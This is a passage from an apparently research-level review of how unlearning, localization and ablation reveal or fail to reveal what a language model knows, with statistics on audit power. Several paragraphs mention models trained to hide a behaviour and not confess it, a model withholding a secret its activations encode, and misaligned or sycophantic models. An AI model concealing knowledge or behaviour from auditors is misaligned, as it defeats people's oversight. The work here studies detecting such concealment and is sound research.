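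OracleGrad's success is also hard to attribute to location, because it differs from SimNPO in which weights it changes, how many it changes, and its loss function. A control would run gradient difference on a different random 15% of the weights. Lee and colleagues included a control of this kind and found no benefit from the right location, but they did not test whether the knowledge came back, so the two studies are compatible. Location might matter for durability but not for immediate forgetting, or OracleGrad's advantage might come mostly from leaving 85% of the eligible weights unchanged.

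*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the second possibility. When the researchers made a model unlearn hazardous biology knowledge, the forgetting score was 0.685 if all the components could change, 0.716 if only a random subset could, and 0.736 if only an equally large subset located by tracing the model's circuits could. More than half of the gain therefore came from limiting the update to a subset, even a random one. When they made it unlearn the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, the located subset scored 0.955 and the random one 0.952.

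Chen and colleagues argue that localization becomes outdated because the important components change during the training meant to target them. Attention components shifted a lot and MLPs much less, which might explain why localization helped a little with facts and hardly at all with skills. In a test on arithmetic, they got better results by locating the components in a model that had already gone through that training. This supports their explanation, but the method has little practical use because the model has to be trained once before the components can be located.

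Even when a fact is located accurately, its location may not be the best place to intervene. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught models synthetic facts through known sets of parameters and then identified those sets with a score of 0.981, on the same scale as LACUNA's. But unlearning worked better at the storage location for only 17 of 36 facts, about what chance would give. Updating through LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model, was better for 35 of the 36. As in the experiments on editing, a fixed choice worked better than following the location of each fact.

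The best weights to change also depend on the unlearning method. When Qian and colleagues selected weights separately for SimNPO and for the method it is based on, the two selections shared only about a quarter of their weights. They recommend ranking weights by the predicted effect of the actual update, including its side effects, instead of by how strongly each weight is associated with the knowledge.

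### Where a fact enters and where it leaves

The best defence of localization involves accepting the evidence against causal tracing. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that editing the components selected by tracing often worked no better than updating the entire model. They attribute this to tracing's focus on the output, which favours components that extract and format an answer. Changing those components may prevent the model from retrieving a fact when asked in one way but not when asked in others.

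Guo and colleagues instead looked for the layers that first supply the fact. They trained probes to read each athlete's sport from the activations and selected the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing either these lookup layers or an equal number of parameters elsewhere. Only the edits to the lookup layers still worked well when the question was changed to multiple choice, with an advantage of more than 40 percentage points over the alternatives.

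The lookup edits were also harder to reverse. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Only this task allowed a comparison, because relearning in the others was too easy or too hard for every method. But the models had learned these facts in ordinary training, so this is more direct evidence about ordinary knowledge than LACUNA can provide.

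*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) also suggests that the end of the network is the wrong place to intervene. It reports that updating only the last two layers works poorly for unlearning, even though the gradients there are large.

Ko, Jang and colleagues (*Where Identity Lives*, 2026) tested directly whether traced layers store information or only pass it on. They used models that answer questions about images and had learned facts about fictional people. To corrupt a run, they swapped the person's face or name for someone else's instead of adding noise. Then they copied weights from the trained model into the original model, which had never learned about these people. If a layer only passes information on, copying its weights should add little. Copying the MLP weights alone gave about 80% of the improvement from copying both the MLP and attention weights. The layers that contributed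 most overlapped with those identified by tracing.

Copying the attention weights alone achieved 58%. The two shares add up to well over 100%, which suggests that the MLPs and attention are partly redundant. Removing the knowledge from the MLPs alone could therefore leave some of it in the model.

When Ko and colleagues unlearned in different places in one of these models, the choice of place mattered a great deal.

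| Layers updated | Correct about people to forget | Correct about people to retain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| MLPs with the largest tracing effects | 50.0% | 76.8% |
| MLPs with middling effects | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| MLPs with the smallest effects | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Random MLPs | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention with large effects | 74.0% | 76.5% |

Tracing showed a clear peak in the attention layers, but updating them caused little forgetting, as one would expect if they mostly pass the information on. The random MLPs are a less useful control than they appear, because updating them badly damaged the model. A gentler update, stopped when the model could still answer 77% of the retained questions, would be a fairer comparison with the traced MLPs.

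These results don't contradict those of Hase and colleagues, who asked whether a fact's own trace predicts the best layer for editing that fact. Ko and colleagues used traces to choose one band of layers for everybody. A band can be a good place to intervene on average even if the differences between individual traces are mostly noise.

### Confining knowledge during training

If developers can't reliably find where a model has put something, they could decide the place in advance. LACUNA's training procedure does this by masking gradients, an approach that Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024 as gradient routing. For text from group $g$, the update is

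$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m^{(g)} \odot \nabla_\theta L,$$

with $m^{(g)}$ equal to 1 only for the group's own weights. Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining sensitive data in this way when a developer has to train on it. General ability suffered little in their models. Scores on four standard benchmarks stayed close to those of the original models, with a largest change of about four points.

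Setting the chosen weights to zero would still remove whatever else they do in these models. The weights already had other functions before training on the personal data began, and training on the general text continued to update them. OracleGrad avoids this by adjusting the weights gradually while preserving other answers. A developer who wants a part that can be deleted without other losses would have to keep general knowledge from depending on it.

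Masking also requires someone to identify and label sensitive text before training, because unlabeled text updates every weight. If each group needs its own 5% of the weights, at most twenty groups fit without overlapping. In LACUNA each group contained about 200 people, so a developer asked to delete one person's data would still have to find it within the weights assigned to the whole group.

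## What an audit of model knowledge can infer from ablation

Confining knowledge during training only helps a developer who decides in advance what to confine. An auditor checks what a finished model knows or does, so they have to work with whatever training produced. They may want to know whether the model has a piece of knowledge, whether it uses that knowledge in a particular task, which parts carry it, or whether an attempt to remove it has worked. The answers can differ. For example, a model may have learned a person's phone number, not use it when drafting a letter to that person, and still give it to anyone who asks.

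| Evidence | What it bears on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A feature is active | Whether a topic came up | The feature may respond to a word with several meanings, and the model may ignore it |
| A probe can decode the information | Whether the model has it | The probe may rely on something that merely goes along with it |
| Removing one part | Whether the model uses that part in this task | A loss may reflect general damage, and no loss may reflect a backup or too few questions |
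| Removing several parts together | Which parts carry the knowledge | The group may leave one route intact, or be so large that anything would fail |
| Steering | What a direction can cause | The model may never use the direction that way by itself |
| Answers to questions | Whether the model has the knowledge and will express it | The model may need a different question, or may withhold the answer |

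### A model that stops writing French

A model can lose the ability to express something it still knows. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, suppressing a single French-specific feature in Google's Gemma 3 suppressed the model's French output but left its comprehension of French and its MMLU score intact. An auditor who only checked whether the model replied in French would have wrongly concluded that it didn't know the language. The paper concludes that such interventions bias what a model says without changing what it knows, and raises the possibility that fine-tuning works the same way.

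Other evidence also suggests that one feature can control which language a model uses. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), changing one feature at one layer of two Gemma models switched the output language with up to 90% success.

Two other studies seem to show deeper damage. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating a language's features significantly reduces the model's abilities in that language only. *LangFIR* (2026) removed the top two features for each of several languages from Llama 3.1 8B, and the model got much worse at predicting text in the matching language but hardly any worse at the others. But a prediction score for French text combines two things:

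$$-\ln P(\text{word}) = -\ln P(\text{French}) - \ln P(\text{word} \mid \text{French}).$$

Suppose an ablation lowers the probability that the next word will be French from 0.98 to 0.10 but leaves the relative probabilities of French words unchanged. The loss on French text then rises by $\ln(0.98/0.10) \approx 2.3$ per word, although the model knows as much French as before. The *LangFIR* result is therefore compatible with the features acting as a switch that selects French as the output language. In the same experiment, removing the features for English changed almost nothing at most layers, but we wouldn't infer from this that Llama doesn't know English.

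The French result also needs some caution, because comprehension may simply be easier to preserve than production. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, abandoned a planned comparison of the two in language models for this reason. To produce a word, a model that always picks its top candidate must rank that word above the rest of its vocabulary, whereas in a typical comprehension test it only has to rank the right answer above one alternative. Mild damage will therefore tend to affect production first, even if both draw on the same knowledge. Translating from French into English is a fairer test, because the model has to produce the answer.

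### Answers that a model recognizes but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much models know beyond what they express. They define knowledge of a fact by how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}.$$

The score can be external, such as the probability that the model generates an answer, or that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also be internal, such as the output of the linear probe that Gekhman and colleagues applied to the model's activations after it had processed a question and a proposed answer. They call knowledge hidden if the internal score gives a higher $K$ than any external one.

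One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. There were two right answers and four wrong ones, which gave eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B's generation probabilities ordered three pairs correctly, its "True" probabilities ordered five, and the probe ordered all eight.

Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of the questions, none of the samples was correct, yet the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one when the researchers added that answer to the list.

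Luck is an unlikely explanation. In 56% of the questions, all the sampled answers were wrong, and the probe ranked the missing correct answer first in about a sixth of these. A random ranking would do that well only if a typical question had about five different wrong answers, which seems too few for 1,000 samples. The probe also doesn't seem to measure how readily the model produces an answer. It was trained on correct answers that the model had generated as its first choice, so a probe that relied on how readily the model produces an answer should have given a low rank to one it never generated.

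The evidence is still about recognition, because the probe is given the answer it evaluates. Barez and colleagues warn that probes in general can also pick up something that merely correlates with the target, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech.

### The case for asking better questions

The right question might bring out knowledge that a model holds but doesn't express. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate stored facts from accessible ones by questioning the model, without looking at its activations. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage where it appears, cut off just before the answer. They count it as known only if the model also answers four differently worded questions, two of which reverse the direction of the fact.

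By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. When reasoning models were allowed to think first, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Thinking helped much less with facts they had not encoded. When models couldn't produce the answer to a reversed question, they could often still recognize it in a multiple-choice test. Calderon and colleagues suggest that "hidden knowledge" may consist of facts that the right context would elicit. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) similarly tests recall by giving the model the first token of the answer and letting it complete the rest.

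On this view, an auditor needs better questions more than access to a model's internals. *AuditBench* (2026) offers some support from a different kind of audit, in which an AI agent investigates models trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to confess it. The agent succeeded most often with tools that only query the model, combined with some supporting structure. Tools that read activations helped with some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group, but never beat the best query-based tools.

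This is a good argument for questioning the model before ablating it. If the model states a fact it could hardly have guessed, the auditor knows that the model has the fact and doesn't need ablation to show it. But *AuditBench* is weaker evidence about ordinary knowledge, because narrow fine-tuning put the hidden behaviours in its models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether results on such models carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

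Questions are also much less informative when they fail to elicit the knowledge, because the auditor can't try every prompt and the model may have learned to conceal the answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model refused to reveal a secret about gender while its activations carried strong signals for "female". A developer who has tried to erase knowledge from a model faces the same difficulty, because the model would fail to answer whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

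### Restoring an erased concept

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, looked for a way to tell removal from suppression in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model that generates images from text. Other researchers had developed six methods to stop such models from drawing a chosen concept. The audit tried to bring the concept back without changing the prompt or the edited model's weights:

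1. Run the original and edited models on matched prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene.
2. Use sparse autoencoders trained on the original model to find 30 features whose response to the concept weakened after the edit.
3. Add the original model's average response on those features to the edited model's activations while it draws new scenes.
4. Compare how often a detector finds the concept with how often it does after the same values are added to random features.

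Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if its detection rate was significantly higher than the random control's and at least 20 percentage points above it. Of 67 combinations of concept and erasure method, 40 met this standard. These were 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos.

The total of 40 is generous because it counts a success under either of two rules for choosing where to intervene. Separately, the rules succeeded 22 and 37 times. The researchers had also looked at the test scenes while designing parts of the audit. In a new test on erased cats, with the intervention fixed beforehand, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none of 48 for random features. This difference is real but falls short of the original 20-point margin.

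Even a clear recovery doesn't prove that the edited model still contained the concept, because the added signal comes from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. The edited model can evidently still turn that signal into a cat, but the information about cats may have come largely from the signal. A model trained without any pictures of cats would be a useful control, though expensive to train. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), which also tests whether features can be restored, rejects comparisons with retrained models as impractical for large systems.

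Failing to recover knowledge doesn't prove that it was erased, either. The chosen features hardly ever brought back the styles of Van Gogh, Monet or Kirchner, but adding the average difference between the original model's activations on the two kinds of prompt restored their brushwork. An auditor who had tried only the features might have certified these styles as erased. In language models, LACUNA avoids some of this uncertainty because its designers know which weights stored the data, but an auditor of an ordinary model doesn't have that information.

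### A feature that predicted failure

Features can also mislead an auditor who wants to know why a model gets something wrong. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* tested GPT-2 Small on 300 sentences like the one about Mary and Tom, and the model completed 79.7% of them correctly. One feature, whose automatic label referred to encryption keys, was on average 56 times as active on the failures as on the successes.

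The feature responds to sentences in which someone hands over "the keys". The model failed on 42 of these 45 sentences but on only 19 of the other 255. When the researchers subtracted the feature at every token in layer 8, the number of correct answers on the 45 sentences fell from three to two. It should have risen if the model was failing because the word "keys" activated the idea of encryption, which then interfered with choosing the name.

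This result rules out the simplest explanation but leaves several others. The feature may be a harmless by-product of the word, the interference may happen in earlier layers, or several features may share the effect. The last possibility has some support because the ten features most strongly associated with failure were almost tied. When the researchers repeated the analysis on four other random sets of sentences, a different feature ranked first each time. Removing all ten together would be an obvious next test.

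The auditors also did not need the feature to predict failure. A classifier that used the model's raw activations scored 0.929, and one that used the top hundred features scored 0.927, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Probes can also decode information that other models make little use of. *Decodability is Not Causality* removed equally large groups of features from Gemma 2 9B. Removing features that a truth probe shared with the model changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that nesting depth was easy to decode from small networks trained on nested brackets. Removing the corresponding directions had almost no effect, whereas blocking a single attention connection to the innermost open bracket made performance on the task collapse.

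### Finding features worth testing

An auditor can't ablate or steer every feature in a dictionary of two million, so they need a way to choose candidates. OpenAI researchers had previously picked features whose activity differed most between a misbehaving model and a normal one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimated how much each feature contributed to a bad answer. This method needs only one model, so an auditor can use it without a normal model for comparison.

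Let $a$ be the activations at one token, $\bar a$ their average over many prompts, and $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$. Let $L$ be the model's loss on the bad answer, which is low when the model finds that answer likely. Mean ablation along $d_i$ would change the loss by approximately

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a$. Once the gradient is available, estimating the effect for another feature takes only a little arithmetic instead of another run of the model. A feature gets a high score if it makes the bad answer more likely and is unusually active on the prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing then subtracted the feature's score for a good answer to the same prompt and averaged over many pairs of answers.

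They tried this on two models, one that had become broadly misaligned after training on false health information and another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the model towards or away from the bad behaviour than the top 100 by difference in activity. The same feature, associated with provocative and outraged language, ranked first for both models. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

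Attribution is a better way to find candidates, but like attribution patching it can miss backups, and it is inaccurate where the gradient changes quickly or is nearly flat. The steering check is also fragile. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 and found that the effects depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context.

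### Forty effects too small to see

Suppose forty features each carry a little of a model's knowledge about a subject. Removing any one of them lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, because 0.65% of all answers go from right to wrong and 0.35% go from wrong to right. How many questions does an auditor need to detect this drop?

If the auditor asks the same questions with and without the feature, only the changed answers matter. Let $f$ be the share of answers that change and $d$ the net loss. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the number of questions is about

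$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{f} + 0.84\sqrt{f - d^2}\big)^2}{d^2}.$$

With $f = 0.01$ and $d = 0.003$, this gives about 8,700. Testing all forty features with a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.23. If the effects are additive, removing all forty features together lowers accuracy by 12 points, which is much easier to detect.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Net loss | Questions needed |
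|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 0.3 points | 8,700 |
| One, corrected for forty tests | 1% | 0.3 points | 18,400 |
| All forty, every change a loss | 12% | 12 points | 63 |
| All forty, changes in both directions | 40% | 12 points | 216 |

The joint test needs fewer than 100 questions if at most about 19% of the answers change. Even in the less favourable case, it needs about 1% as many questions as the corrected single tests.

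Even with 1,000 questions, an auditor would have only about a 16% chance of detecting any given feature, or roughly 1% after the correction. The auditor would most likely detect none of the forty, and might then report that no feature carries the knowledge, although the forty together account for 12 points of accuracy.

The joint test still needs a matched control, and it can't show how much each of the forty features contributes to the loss. If the features are redundant or form a chain, the joint loss may be far from 12 points.

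### Reporting that an ablation had no effect

According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a negative result supports only the conclusion "not established", and only for the intervention, location, measure and strength the researchers tested. A report of no effect is therefore useful only if it describes all four.

An auditor should first report the units and how they were grouped. For features, that includes the dictionary, the layer, the tokens and how accurately the dictionary reconstructs the activations. According to *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), this accuracy limits what an analysis of features can establish. The auditor should also report whether features were removed singly or together, and how the groups were chosen.

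Results also depend on the kind of ablation and how it is coded. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program meant to remove one attention head of GPT-2 Small at a time. The program zeroed part of the attention block's output after the model had mixed the heads together, so it removed part of many heads' output instead. The corrected version gave almost unrelated results, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads.

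An auditor also needs evidence that the ablation removed the target information. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), removing a direction at layer 24 left that information almost perfectly decodable, with scores of 0.91 to 1.00. The study therefore draws no causal conclusion from the model's unchanged behaviour.

Controls should include cases where the test ought to detect an effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ablated directions chosen to affect the prediction of particular words. The test detected all of them at one layer of a small model but only 7% at a layer of a larger one, where most of the ablations did not have the intended effect, so a null result at that second layer would mean very little. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found the same kind of problem in a test of whether a direction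 belongs to a group of moral concepts. At one token, directions known to belong scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 that marked the upper range for random directions, so a low score there couldn't show that anything was absent.

Reblitz-Richardson also recommends calculating power before running the experiment. Power also depends on the choice of measure. GPT-2 Small got none of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy, but one could still have lowered the probability it gave to the right answer.

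A nonsignificant result doesn't mean there is no effect. An equivalence test can help tell the two apart by checking whether the data exclude any difference larger than a stated margin. In one comparison in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the average difference was 0.021, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.009 to 0.051. The interval includes zero, so an ordinary test would find no significant difference. But it also extends just past the chosen margin of 0.05, so the result does not establish that the two conditions were equivalent.

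A good report on one of the forty invented features might state that the auditor subtracted it at every token in one layer, left the other 39 in place, and found no net change in accuracy on 1,000 questions. It would add that subtracting a direction known to matter did lower accuracy at the same layer, and that the result rules out a loss of more than about 0.6 points. Forty such reports would still be consistent with a combined loss of up to 25 points.
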